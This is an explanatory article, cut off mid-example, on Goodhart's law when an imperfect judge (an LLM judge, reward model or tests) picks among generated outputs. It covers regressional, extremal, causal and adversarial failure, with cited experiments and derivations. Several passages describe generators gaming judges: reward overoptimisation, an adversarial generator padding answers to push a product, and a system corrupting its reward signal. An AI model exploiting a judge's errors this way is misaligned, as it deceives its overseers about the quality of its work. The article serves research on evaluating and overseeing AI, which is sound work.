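# Goodhart's law when outputs are selected by an imperfect judge: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial failure

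## Choosing among outputs with an imperfect judge

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it. It began as a remark about monetary policy. AI researchers now use it to describe a problem with a common procedure in which a model produces several candidate outputs, an imperfect judge scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. With more candidates, the winner's score goes up, but a growing part of that score may come from the judge's mistakes.

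### Sixteen programs and one judge

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, ran this procedure on 120 problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming exercises. A small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 16 programs for each problem. The same model then read each program alongside the problem and accepted or rejected it without running it. The procedure picked one of the accepted programs for each problem at random. Zhou also ran every program against unit tests (small checks that code returns the right output) that the model never saw. With a single program per problem, the judge accepted about 47% of them and 27% were correct. With 16 to choose from, the judge accepted about 88% of the selected programs and 29% were correct.

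The *generator* is the model or process that produces the candidates. The *judge* scores or accepts them in place of the standard the user cares about. It can be a language model (as here), a reward model (a model trained to predict which outputs people prefer), a set of unit tests, or a person. *True quality* is how good a candidate is by the user's own standard, and the *judge score* is the number or verdict used in its place. Experiments need a trusted measure of true quality, called the *gold standard*; Zhou's was the hidden tests. A *false positive* is a wrong or bad candidate that the judge accepts.

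*Best-of-N* means drawing N candidates for one prompt and keeping the one with the highest judge score. In accept-or-reject sampling, the judge marks each candidate yes or no, and the user discards the rejected ones and draws again if necessary. Zhou's experiment combines the two by fixing N at 16 and using a yes-or-no judge score.

Similar setups also use much stronger models. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 writes solutions to small Python tasks in batches of eight. Half of each solution's score is its pass rate on a visible set of unit tests, and the other half comes from Claude Opus 4.8 as judge. The best two solutions seed the next batch, and the process runs for twelve rounds, producing 96 candidates. The paper describes this loop as ordinary in production systems.

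People accept an imperfect judge because recognising a correct program often takes less skill than writing one. If so, a judge weaker than the generator could still improve what the user receives, even when the generator's work becomes too difficult or too plentiful for people to check, and nobody would have to label answers by hand. Zhou identifies the premise shared by a family of self-training methods, which is that a model's judgement of an answer is good enough to use in place of the answer's actual correctness.

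Simple arithmetic makes the hope look reasonable. In a separate check of single programs by the same small model, Zhou found that 30% were correct and that the judge accepted 44.5% of the wrong ones. The judge's overall acceptance rate implies that it accepted about 88% of the right ones. Among the programs such a judge accepts, the correct share is

$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.88}{0.30 \times 0.88 + 0.70 \times 0.445} \approx 0.46.$$

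So a judge that accepts nearly half of all bad programs should raise accuracy from 30% to 46%, but best-of-16 gained only two percentage points. A likely reason is that the 46% figure combines easy and hard problems, and much of the predicted gain comes from accepting more programs on the easy ones. Best-of-16 has to return one program for every problem, including those where all 16 fail. It needs a judge that can distinguish between programs for the *same* problem, which acceptance rates over a whole benchmark do not measure.

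### How hard the judge selects

*Selection pressure* is how hard the procedure optimises the judge score. Two common measures are N and the KL divergence between the selected outputs and the generator's ordinary outputs. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, in units called nats. Here it is the average, over the selected outputs, of the natural logarithm of how many times likelier selection has made each one.

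For best-of-N the calculation is short. Suppose that no two outputs tie, and replace each output by its rank $u$, the fraction of the generator's outputs that score below it. The rank of a single draw is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of N draws has a rank below $u$ only if all N do, which happens with probability $u^N$, so the winner's rank has density $Nu^{N-1}$. The average of the logarithm of that density is

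$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

This gives 0 for N = 1, about 1.8 nats for N = 16, about 5.9 for N = 1,000 and about 10 for N = 60,000. The last two values of N come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which fitted a curve to results up to N = 1,000 and then tested its predictions up to N = 60,000. In this range, each doubling of N adds a little under 0.7 nats, so taking sixty times as many samples added only about four nats.

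The formula is exact only when there are no ties. Otherwise it is an upper bound, as *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) states, and the bound can be very loose. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives a case where the exact divergence is $\log 2 - h(1/2^n)$, where $h(p)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. This is the divergence for a generator with two equally likely outputs, because best-of-n returns the worse one only if all n draws produce it. The true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. A yes-or-no judge imposes a similar ceiling. If it accepts half of a generator's outputs for some prompt, no number of draws can push the divergence past 0.69 nats, because the judge does not rank accepted outputs. Choosing among Zhou's 16 programs therefore exerted at most 1.8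 nats of pressure, and probably much less on many problems.

The formula also assumes independent draws, so it does not cover the 96-candidate loop above, where earlier winners shape later batches. KL also does not put different methods on a common scale, so comparisons within one method are safer. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which changes the generator's weights step by step, took far more KL than best-of-N to produce both the gains and the later losses. They point out that a generator can drift in ways unrelated to the score, which adds KL without changing anything of interest, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a lot and add very little KL.

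In their experiments, a large reward model stood in for human raters as the gold standard, and smaller reward models served as judges. As selection pressure increased, the gold-standard score first rose and then fell, while the judge score kept rising. *Overoptimisation* is the later stage, where more selection raises the judge score but lowers true quality. Zhou's 16 programs do not show it, because their true quality stayed roughly the same while the judge's approval rose.

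### Four ways for score and quality to come apart

Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, wrote in a paper the Reserve Bank of Australia published in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". A profile of Goodhart in *Central Banking* traces the more familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

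Neither version explains why the regularity collapses. In December 2017 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in the post *Goodhart Taxonomy* that the name "Goodhart's law" covers at least four different mechanisms. Garrabrant reported in MIRI's *New paper* (2018) that David Manheim had helped turn the post into a paper. That paper, Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), added simple models and several subtypes.

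The four failures are easiest to compare in one example, where a judge gives longer answers higher scores and longer answers do tend to be better.

- *Regressional Goodhart*: selecting for a high score also selects for the noise in the score. The longest of 16 answers is probably better than average, but it is probably also a bit more long-winded than its content deserves, so its score overstates its quality.
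- *Extremal Goodhart*: selection reaches unusual candidates for which the usual link between score and quality no longer holds. Among many thousands of answers there is one that runs to forty pages, and it wins although no reader would want it.
- *Causal Goodhart*: someone changes a feature in a way that raises the score by a path that does not raise quality. Well-informed answers are longer because they have more to cover, so an instruction to write at greater length produces more words and no more information.
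- *Adversarial Goodhart*: an agent with its own goal shapes the candidates so that the judge's selection serves that goal. A generator that is out to promote a certain product writes its fullest answers whenever it recommends that product, and the judge picks the recommendation along with the length.

Garrabrant considers regressional Goodhart the most benign of the four and the hardest to avoid, since it appears whenever the score and the goal differ at all. If it is the only failure present, the highest-scoring candidate is still the best bet. The forty-page answer involves another failure, so its high score doesn't make it the best bet.

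### Objections to the taxonomy

Regressional Goodhart may not be a case of Goodhart's law. A later post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, discusses Garrabrant's example of height as a proxy for basketball skill. The best player is only 6′3″, so choosing the tallest person will not find the best player. But if seven-foot people are better on average than people of 6′3″, height is as good a measure at the top of the range as it was lower down, and the relationship between height and skill has not collapsed. On this view, regressional Goodhart is just the ordinary error that comes with any imperfect measurement.

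The objection is historically correct. Manheim and Garrabrant admit in a footnote that their categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed, and *Goodhart Taxonomy* names adversarial failure as the main mechanism behind the original law. The regressional category is still worth keeping for best-of-N, because the winner's score will overestimate its quality even when nothing else is wrong. The category also helps with diagnosis. Gao and colleagues show that well-behaved noise cannot by itself make true quality fall as the score rises, so when they saw a fall, they had reason to look for another cause.

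The adversarial category, by contrast, covers too much. *Some Comments* asks whether executives who inflate an earnings report belong in the same category as an AI system that finds it easier to corrupt its reward signal than to do its task. Manheim and Garrabrant had already divided the category in two. In the first type, an agent that already had other goals exploits the choice of metric. In the second, the incentive creates the problem, as in the story of colonial officials in India who paid for dead cobras and so gave people a reason to breed them.

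A more practical difficulty is that careful readers classify the same case differently. Suppose informative answers are both longer and better, so a judge has learned to reward length, and selection by this judge yields longer answers that are no better. Gao and colleagues call this causal Goodhart. By the test in the post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, it is not, because causal Goodhart goes away when one only picks among existing candidates, as best-of-N does. The 2018 paper agrees with the post, stating that a mistaken view of the causes, combined with selection alone, leads to regressional or extremal failures.

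*Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* (Mateusz, 2025) offers a rival classification. It starts from a causal diagram, which shows which variables influence which, and sorts failures by whether the decision-maker is wrong about which arrows exist, what function each arrow represents, or how the random terms behave. Garrabrant's causal kind becomes an error about arrows, and the extremal kind becomes an error about functions. The regressional kind becomes a direct arrow from the action to the measure that bypasses the target, which is close to what Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation and count as causal. Any claim about how often each failure occurs therefore depends on the definitions used, and the line between regressional and causal is the least settled.

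### Route and source

*Some Comments* also objects, though less firmly, that regressional, extremal and causal Goodhart are defined statistically, while adversarial Goodhart is defined in terms of agents. This makes it hard to show that the four categories are mutually exclusive. In fact they aren't, because the first three describe how score and quality diverge, and the fourth describes who caused the divergence.

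Adversarial failure works through the other three kinds. Manheim and Garrabrant write that an agent can cause harm by creating extremal effects, worsening the regressional effects that are always present, or intervening causally. In a comment under *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, Manheim claims more generally that every failure involving several agents is also one that a single agent could have, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. Mateusz reaches a similar conclusion from the other scheme, treating adversarial failure as a special case of an environment that has changed since the decision-maker learned about it.

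The generator that promotes a product could submit its recommendation in many slightly different wordings, so that one of them gets a lucky score. It could deliberately write the forty-page answer to exploit the judge's errors on such answers. Or it could pad only the answers that contain the recommendation. Each of these also happens without an adversary, through chance draws or a clumsy instruction. Garrabrant expects the extremal route to be especially convenient for an adversary, because controlling a few candidates with extreme scores is easier than controlling every candidate.

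Determining which failure dominates therefore involves two questions. The first is whether the winning outputs were lucky, were unlike any on which the judge was reliable, or had a feature that raises scores without improving quality. The second is whether such outputs reached the judge through chance, training or an agent's own aims.

The two can vary separately, as in Zhou's experiments. The 16 programs per problem came from ordinary sampling, with no prior training against the judge. In another experiment, Zhou had a model answer school mathematics problems with its reasoning suppressed, judge its own answers, and train on its own approvals. The share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from 65% to 91%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. Training had moved the generator towards answers the judge would accept, without requiring the generator to have a goal of its own. Comparison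 with a gold standard gives the number of false positives in both experiments, but identifying their source also requires knowing how the candidates were made.

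## Regressional: selecting for the judge's noise

The winner of a best-of-N selection tends to be worse than its score suggests, even when the judge has no systematic faults. Such a judge doesn't favor long answers or confident wording, and its errors raise a score as often as they lower one. A simple model of the noise shows how much worse the winner tends to be.

### The Gaussian case

Suppose the true quality $Q$ of the candidates for one prompt is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The judge score is $S = Q + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ is independent of $Q$ and normal with mean 0 and variance $v$. The scores then have variance $1+v$, so the highest-scoring of $N$ candidates has an expected score of $m_N\sqrt{1+v}$, where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws.

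To find the winner's quality, we need to know how much quality a given score implies. For two jointly normal variables with mean 0, the expected value of one given the other is a straight line whose slope is their covariance divided by the variance of the known one. The covariance of $Q$ and $S$ is 1, so

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S = s] = \frac{s}{1+v}.$$

Selection does not alter this relation, because the judge chose by score alone. The winner therefore has expected quality

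$$\frac{m_N\sqrt{1+v}}{1+v} = \frac{m_N}{\sqrt{1+v}}.$$

Here are the values, in standard deviations of quality, for a judge whose noise varies as much as quality does ($v = 1$) and for a much noisier judge ($v = 9$).

| N | $m_N$ | Score, v = 1 | Quality, v = 1 | Score, v = 9 | Quality, v = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 5.58 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 10.25 | 1.03 |

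With $v = 1$, half of the winner's score is noise. The overstatement grows from 1.25 at N = 16 to 2.29 at N = 1,000, but quality grows too. Because $m_N$ rises with every extra candidate, this kind of noise makes further selection less productive but never harmful on average, whatever the value of $v$. A perfect judge would achieve quality $m_N$, and the noisy judge achieves a fraction $1/\sqrt{1+v}$ of that gain. This fraction equals the correlation between score and quality, so an experimenter can measure it.

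Dividing every score by $1+v$ would remove the overstatement but leave the ranking unchanged. If the judge is equally noisy about every candidate, the one with the highest score still has the highest expected quality. If the noise differs between candidates, one with a lower score can be the better choice. For example, if one candidate scores 2.5 with noise variance 1 and another scores 2.0 with noise variance 0.25, their expected qualities are 1.25 and 1.6.

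### The winner's curse and the optimizer's curse

The same effect in auctions is called the winner's curse. When several companies bid on an oil lease, the one with the highest estimate of its value wins and tends to overpay. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, calculates that a bidder with a perfect estimate wins against nine others only if all nine underestimate the value, which happens about once in 500 auctions.

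In an auction of this sort, every bidder is judging the same item, so winning is evidence only of a large error. Best-of-N is closer to what Smith and Winkler called the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper of that name. Someone estimates the value of several different options and takes the one that looks best. Even if all the estimates are unbiased and the choice is sensible, that person should expect some disappointment. Arbuzov covers both cases with one formula for the winner's overstatement, $m_N\sqrt{V(1-\lambda)}$, where $V$ is the variance of the error and $\lambda$ is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true quality. Setting $V = v$ and $\lambda = 1/(1+v)$ gives the gap between score and quality in the table above. The auction is the case $\lambda = 0$. A programming problem on which all 16 attempts fail is another example of that case, because the attempts' scores differ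 only by the judge's error.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in systems that edit themselves. In their main experiments, a Qwen model rewrites its own instructions for a task such as classifying questions. Each round, the model writes four new versions, and the loop scores them on a small set of test items and keeps the best one if it beats the current version. The test items are the judge, and their noise is sampling error, with variance inversely proportional to the number of items. A separate set of 600 items serves as the gold standard.

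In a pre-registered study, when the loop had 16 selection items, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on those items than on held-out ones. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Hu and Tang also compared the Gaussian model's predictions with the overstatement measured for 72 changes accepted in the first round, before any test items were reused. With 16 items, the average overstatement was 9.1 points and the Gaussian model predicted 9.0. With 64 items, the average was 3.2 points and the prediction was 3.8. The predictions were close only on average, and for some combinations of model and task they were off by several points.

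Other groups' prompt optimisers have the same problem. GEPA evolves a program's instructions and returns the version with the best validation score. With 16 validation items, the improvement on a question-classification task was 38.8 points in validation but 19.2 on held-out data. On a banking-query task, it was 18.8 points in validation and 1.2 on held-out data. Both results fit the Gaussian picture, in which the winner scores too high but is usually still an improvement.

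These loops are an exception to the claim that noise never makes selection harmful. Best-of-N has to return one of the candidates, whereas a loop can keep its current version. Hu and Tang consider a case where every proposed change is equally harmful. Each extra candidate gives noise another chance to make a harmful change score above the current version, so performance declines faster with more candidates, even though the judge scores every accepted change as a gain. If a change does harm equal to one standard deviation of the noise, the judge accepts it about 16% of the time and, when it does, scores it as an improvement of about half a standard deviation.

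The premise is plausible, since after the first rewrite, only 4 to 39% of later rewrites in the exploratory runs improved on the version they would replace. An early run on the banking task seemed to show the predicted decline, but the pre-registered repeat did not clearly reproduce it. Loops with 16 items ended 0.6 points below their starting instructions, with a standard error of 0.7, while their own scores rose by 12.5 points.

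### Why a judge's overall accuracy misleads

The fraction $1/\sqrt{1+v}$ depends on the noise relative to the spread of quality among candidates *for the same prompt*. People usually validate a judge by computing one correlation between its scores and trusted labels across a whole dataset, which can be much higher than this fraction.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the difference on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four candidate answers, most of them from variants of one model, and GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. Across all answers, the judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference labels. Subtracting each prompt's average from both lowered the correlation to 0.27.

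Some prompts get poor answers from every model, and the judge's scores and the labels both reflect this. Differences between prompts accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the judge's scores and four fifths of the variation in the labels. This kind of agreement helps when comparing whole models, but not when choosing among four answers to the same prompt.

Landesberg measures a judge's usefulness by its *recovery*, the share of the gain from perfect selection over random choice that the judge achieves. GPT-5's recovery was 21%. It picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random choice. In the Gaussian model, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation for any N, so the model predicts 27%. Its predictions are also fairly accurate for five other judges, which Landesberg ran on 500 of the prompts.

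| Judge | Global correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

A within-prompt correlation of 0.70 corresponds to $v \approx 1$, the better judge in the Gaussian table, while 0.27 corresponds to $v \approx 13$, worse than either judge there. The labels are only stand-ins for quality, so the exact values matter less than the consistent drop from the global to the within-prompt correlation.

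The composition of the benchmark matters just as much. Landesberg's dataset also contained a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt. Including those answers raised GPT-5's global correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at telling the serious candidates apart. In ordinary best-of-N, the candidates are harder to tell apart because they all come from one generator and resemble each other more. In a best-of-N pilot with GPT-4.1-mini as judge, the global correlation was 0.70, the within-prompt correlation was 0.29 and recovery was 2.2%. The pilot had only 24 prompts, so the recovery figure could easily be far off.

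GPT-5 was a weak judge partly because it used only about 20 distinct scores, so two thirds of the pairs of answers to the same prompt tied. In a test on 7,000 pairs, Landesberg instead showed the judge both answers at once and asked which was better. Ties fell from 60% to 4%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. When the separate scores had tied but the labels differed, the direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time, so the judge could often distinguish answers it had scored the same.

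That improvement came from choices between two answers, and some pairs were easy because one answer was unhelpful. It did not carry over to a stricter test with four candidates, where the judge compared every answer with every other. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini's recovery was 12.3% with comparisons and 26.2% with separate scores. GPT-5 also did worse with comparisons, recovering 68.6% compared with 79.8% for separate scores on 40 prompts. Rescaling the scores without changing their order raised the five judges' global correlations by about 23% on average but left recovery almost unchanged, because it cannot change which answer wins.

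### Picking one candidate from several

Accuracy on pairs is another headline figure that makes a judge look better than it is. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from the work of research agents, AI systems that search for sources and write reports. They took a record of an agent's work, inserted one flaw, such as a claim that the evidence does not support, and checked whether a judge scored the original higher than the altered copy. The best judges did so for 45.7% of flaws in reasoning, 54.5% of those in tool use and 47.5% of those in the final report. A tie counts as a failure, so a judge that often misses the flaw can score below 50%.

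The judge's accuracy fell further when it had to pick the original from a group that also contained four to seven flawed versions. The drop was largest for long records of an agent's steps and smaller for finished reports. Wang and colleagues conclude that judge scores are less reliable for best-of-N selection than for comparing isolated pairs.

Much of such a fall would occur even if the judge assessed each candidate just as accurately. Suppose a sound candidate is better than each flawed candidate by one standard deviation of the judge's noise, and the noise is normal and independent. The sound candidate beats a given rival 76% of the time, but it beats five rivals at once only about 45% of the time, because it has to outscore whichever rival the noise favors most. This is another case of the winner's curse, and a pairwise benchmark doesn't measure it.

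Even pairwise agreement is low when work is hard to check. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose between proposals for AI safety research. The best model matched the experts' labels on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. The standard error on the 60% is about five percentage points. If quality and scores are jointly normal, agreement on a share $p$ of pairs implies a correlation of $\sin(\pi(p - \tfrac{1}{2}))$. If we treat the experts' labels as true quality, the correlation is 0.31 for the model and 0.75 for humans, so the best model would capture a little under a third of the gain from perfect selection. Sarah Wang reran the test in "GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE..." (November 2026), and two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. A judge at chance has a correlation of zero, so the proposal it ranks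 first out of 1,000 has a very high score but is expected to be no better than one chosen at random.

### Light and heavy tails

Everything so far has assumed normal noise. Normal distributions have *light tails*, so very large values are extremely rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $x$ eventually falls more slowly than any exponential, or formally if $e^{tx}\Pr(\varepsilon > x)$ goes to infinity as $x$ grows, for every $t > 0$. Under hard selection, the weight of the noise's tail determines whether the winner is any good.

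A candidate of quality $q$ scores above a threshold $t$ if its noise exceeds $t - q$. If the noise is normal with variance 1, a candidate of quality 2 is about 4,700 times as likely as one of quality 0 to pass a threshold of 5, and about 80 million times as likely to pass a threshold of 10. Raising the threshold therefore favours quality more and more strongly. With heavy-tailed noise, the advantage can shrink instead. If the noise exceeds $x$ with probability $x^{-3}$ for $x \geq 1$, the better candidate is 4.6 times as likely to pass a threshold of 5, but only 6% more likely to pass a threshold of 100. Either candidate needs an enormous error to score above 100, and two units of quality barely change the probability of an error that large.

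Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved both halves of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They wrote the score as quality plus an independent error and examined the average quality of candidates that score above $t$ as $t$ goes to infinity.

- If the error's tail is light enough that $\Pr(\varepsilon > t+1)/\Pr(\varepsilon > t)$ goes to 0, and quality has a finite mean and no upper limit, then average quality grows without limit.
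- If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense than the definition above) and its tail is heavier than that of quality by a sufficient margin, then average quality returns to the generator's ordinary average.

The limit with heavy tails is called catastrophic Goodhart. The whole gain from selection disappears, so the user might as well have taken a random output. As long as errors are independent of quality, selection cannot push average quality below where it started, because a better candidate is always at least as likely to pass a threshold as a worse one.

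Selecting from more candidates can still give a worse result. For example, a judge might measure quality perfectly except that one candidate in 1,000, chosen by chance, gets a bonus of 20 points. With N = 100, the winner's expected quality is about 2.3, close to what a perfect judge would achieve. With N = 1,000, at least one candidate usually has the bonus, and expected quality falls to about 1.4. With N = 5,000, it is about 1.1. After that it rises again, because many candidates now have the bonus and the judge picks the best of them. The bonus has a maximum, so this error is light-tailed and the theorem's guarantee eventually holds, but few users will draw enough samples to benefit. In practice, the result depends on the shape of the errors over the range that the selection can reach.

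Heavy tails also make KL divergence an unreliable measure of safety. Kwa and colleagues show that if a generator's scores are heavy-tailed, another generator can have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original. The new generator gives a small probability, about $c/t$, to outputs that score above $t$. This adds at least about $c$ to the average score however large $t$ is. The divergence still goes to zero as $t$ grows, because in a heavy tail the original probability of such outputs falls more slowly than exponentially. A generator trained under a tight limit on KL can therefore still get almost all its reward from rare errors by the judge.

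### What reward models' tails look like

To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models in 2024, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to score 30,000 strings of random tokens and 16,000 responses from a small chat model. Scores for the chat responses were close to normally distributed. For the random strings, the smaller model's scores also looked normally distributed, while the larger model's were ambiguous. A search for strings with extreme scores found only strings with modest scores, which the chat model would almost never have produced.

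This evidence of light tails has two gaps. The researchers measured scores rather than errors, although light-tailed scores would be unusual if the errors in them were heavy-tailed. The search also covered only a tiny part of the possible inputs. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also reports that common open reward models often look roughly light-tailed on prompts like those they were trained on. Its researchers had to create heavy tails artificially for their experiments. None of this covers the private reward models of the large AI companies. Kwa and colleagues mention heavy-tailed errors in OpenAI's reward models as one possible explanation for the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues saw.

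### When errors depend on quality

The stronger objection to these theorems is that a judge's errors are not independent of quality, as random noise added to every candidate alike would be. A judge is usually reliable on ordinary answers and much less so on strange ones, and an answer written to manipulate the judge can be both bad and highly rated. Independence still has some merit as a first approximation, because the features that win undeserved approval, such as an optimistic tone, may have little to do with the features that make an answer good.

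Kwa and colleagues accept that independence seems to fail in practice, and they think this failure reconciles their results with those of Gao and colleagues. Light-tailed, independent errors should not produce overoptimisation. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested look light-tailed, yet overoptimisation happens. They suggest that outputs which exploit a judge's errors also tend to have features that people dislike.

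Kwa and colleagues also show that it is not enough to assume that the judge is unbiased at every level of quality and that its errors have light tails. In their example, quality is normal with variance 1. The judge's error is normal with variance 4 for middling candidates, those within one standard deviation of the average, and zero for everyone else. If the required score is 8, an exceptional candidate needs a true quality of 8, which has a probability below one in a quadrillion. A middling candidate needs only a large error, which a few in 100,000 get, so nearly all winners are middling. Kwa and colleagues say that average quality among the winners tends to 0 as the required score rises. The limit should be 1, because better candidates within the middling group need a smaller error to pass, but either way average quality stays bounded. It would have grown without limit if the judge had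 been equally noisy about everyone, so making the judge perfectly accurate about the best candidates has made hard selection worse.

Other researchers have worked out how much harm dependence can cause. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far does not help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the tail of the error distribution determines which form applies. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the assumption of independence in two examples.

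In one, quality and error are jointly normal with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$. Average quality above a high threshold $m$ is then approximately

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m.$$

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that quality varies more than error does. The fraction is then always positive, and quality keeps rising with the threshold however quality and error are correlated. They call this form benign because the user still gains, even though score and quality become almost uncorrelated among the selected candidates. Without the assumption, the fraction can be negative, because a judge may mark good work down so heavily that better work tends to get lower scores. With $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $c = -1.5$, the fraction is $-0.25$, so quality falls by a quarter of a point for each extra point of score.

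Their other example has heavy-tailed errors that tend to be large where quality is low. Quality is never negative and averages 1. In one version, candidates whose error exceeds 10 have an average quality of 0.01. As the threshold rises, average quality falls to zero, so the user does far worse than with a random candidate. Surprisingly, quality falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. Which candidates receive the errors can matter more than how large the errors are, and a curve in which quality turns downward is a reason to suspect that error depends on quality.

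### Scores with a maximum

Many judges mark out of 100 or give only a pass or fail, and a score with a maximum cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues point out that the same is true of scores from any model that reads inputs of limited length, because there are only finitely many inputs. They treat a score as heavy-tailed for practical purposes if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its actual range. Capping the score rules out the catastrophic case, but it causes problems where the real stakes have heavy tails. For example, a trading program whose reward cannot fall below a fixed amount has no incentive to keep a very large loss from growing.

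Ties are the more common problem. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) describe scores between 0 and 1 for which the share of candidates within $u$ of the maximum is roughly $u^{1/\kappa}$. If $\kappa = 5$, about 40% of candidates score above 0.99. If $\kappa = 0.2$, about one in ten billion does. They call the crowded case heavy-tailed, a different use of the term that refers to many candidates near the maximum rather than a few far above the rest. They argue that best-of-N works well when high scores are rare and is most likely to go wrong when the top is crowded.

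A pass-or-fail judge is the extreme case. For any one prompt, the share of right answers among those the judge accepts, calculated as earlier for Zhou's judge, does not depend on N. Extra candidates help only until the judge has accepted one. Finer scales can behave in nearly the same way. In Landesberg's experiment, candidates tied for GPT-5's highest score on 99% of the prompts in a sample of 500, so chance decided most of the selections. Scoring each answer five times and averaging the scores cut those ties to 29%, and accuracy rose from 48.4% to 51.4%.

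## Extremal: selecting candidates on which the judge is unreliable

Reward models learn from ordinary outputs and are usually tested on them too, but best-of-N with a large N selects an output with an unusually high score. If the judge's errors are larger or more one-sided among such outputs, the selected output will be worse than the Gaussian model predicts, and increasing N can lower true quality rather than just waste effort.

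### Two ways for the link to break

Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart into two forms. In *model insufficiency*, a single relationship between an output's features and its quality holds everywhere, but the judge has learned a simplified version that is accurate only where most of the data lies. For example, a low-degree polynomial may fit the observed range well because the higher-order terms are small there, but selection then moves to a range where those terms are large. In a *change of regime*, the judge may have learned exactly the right relationship for everything observed, but a different relationship holds further out. In Manheim and Garrabrant's examples from meteorology, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, and the relationship between height and wind speed changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

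*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example of model insufficiency. The paper is about choices such as prices and medical treatments, but the mathematics also applies to judges. Each option is a number $t$ between 0 and 1. Its quality rises linearly from 0 to a maximum of 1 at $t = 0.99$, then drops to 0 at $t = 1$. An analyst with unlimited, noiseless data on options from the whole range fits a straight line through the origin. The line has slope 0.995 and a root-mean-square error below 0.06, because almost all options lie on the rising part. But it ranks $t = 1$ first, predicting a quality of 0.995 when the true quality is 0.

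Suppose the fitted line is the judge and N candidates are drawn uniformly from the range. The expected quality of the highest-scoring candidate is 0.50 for N = 1, 0.87 for N = 16, 0.63 for N = 100 and 0.10 for N = 1,000. There is no noise, so averaging repeated scores or refitting the line on fresh data of the same kind would not help. Checking accuracy would not help either, though it is a common defence. Bastani and colleagues found 53 papers in *Management Science* that used a fitted model to estimate the benefit of decisions optimised with such a model, and 25 of them cited the model's accuracy as a justification.

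Garrabrant's example of a change of regime is a pair of correlated normal variables cut off at a boundary. Without the boundary, the pair shows only regressional Goodhart. For a numerical example, take the judge from the Gaussian table whose noise has the same variance as quality, and suppose that every candidate scoring above 5 has only average quality, 0.

| N | Winner's quality, no boundary | Winner's quality, boundary at 5 |
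|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.24 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.80 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.32 |

Only about one candidate in 4,900 scores above the boundary. A researcher who checked the judge on 1,000 ordinary outputs would have an 82% chance of seeing no such candidates, and best-of-16 would work almost exactly as it would under the Gaussian model. But with best-of-10,000, 87% of winners score above the boundary.

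### An informative judge that ruins heavy selection

The bad outputs do not have to be that rare. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with only three possible outputs.

| Output | Probability | True quality | Judge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

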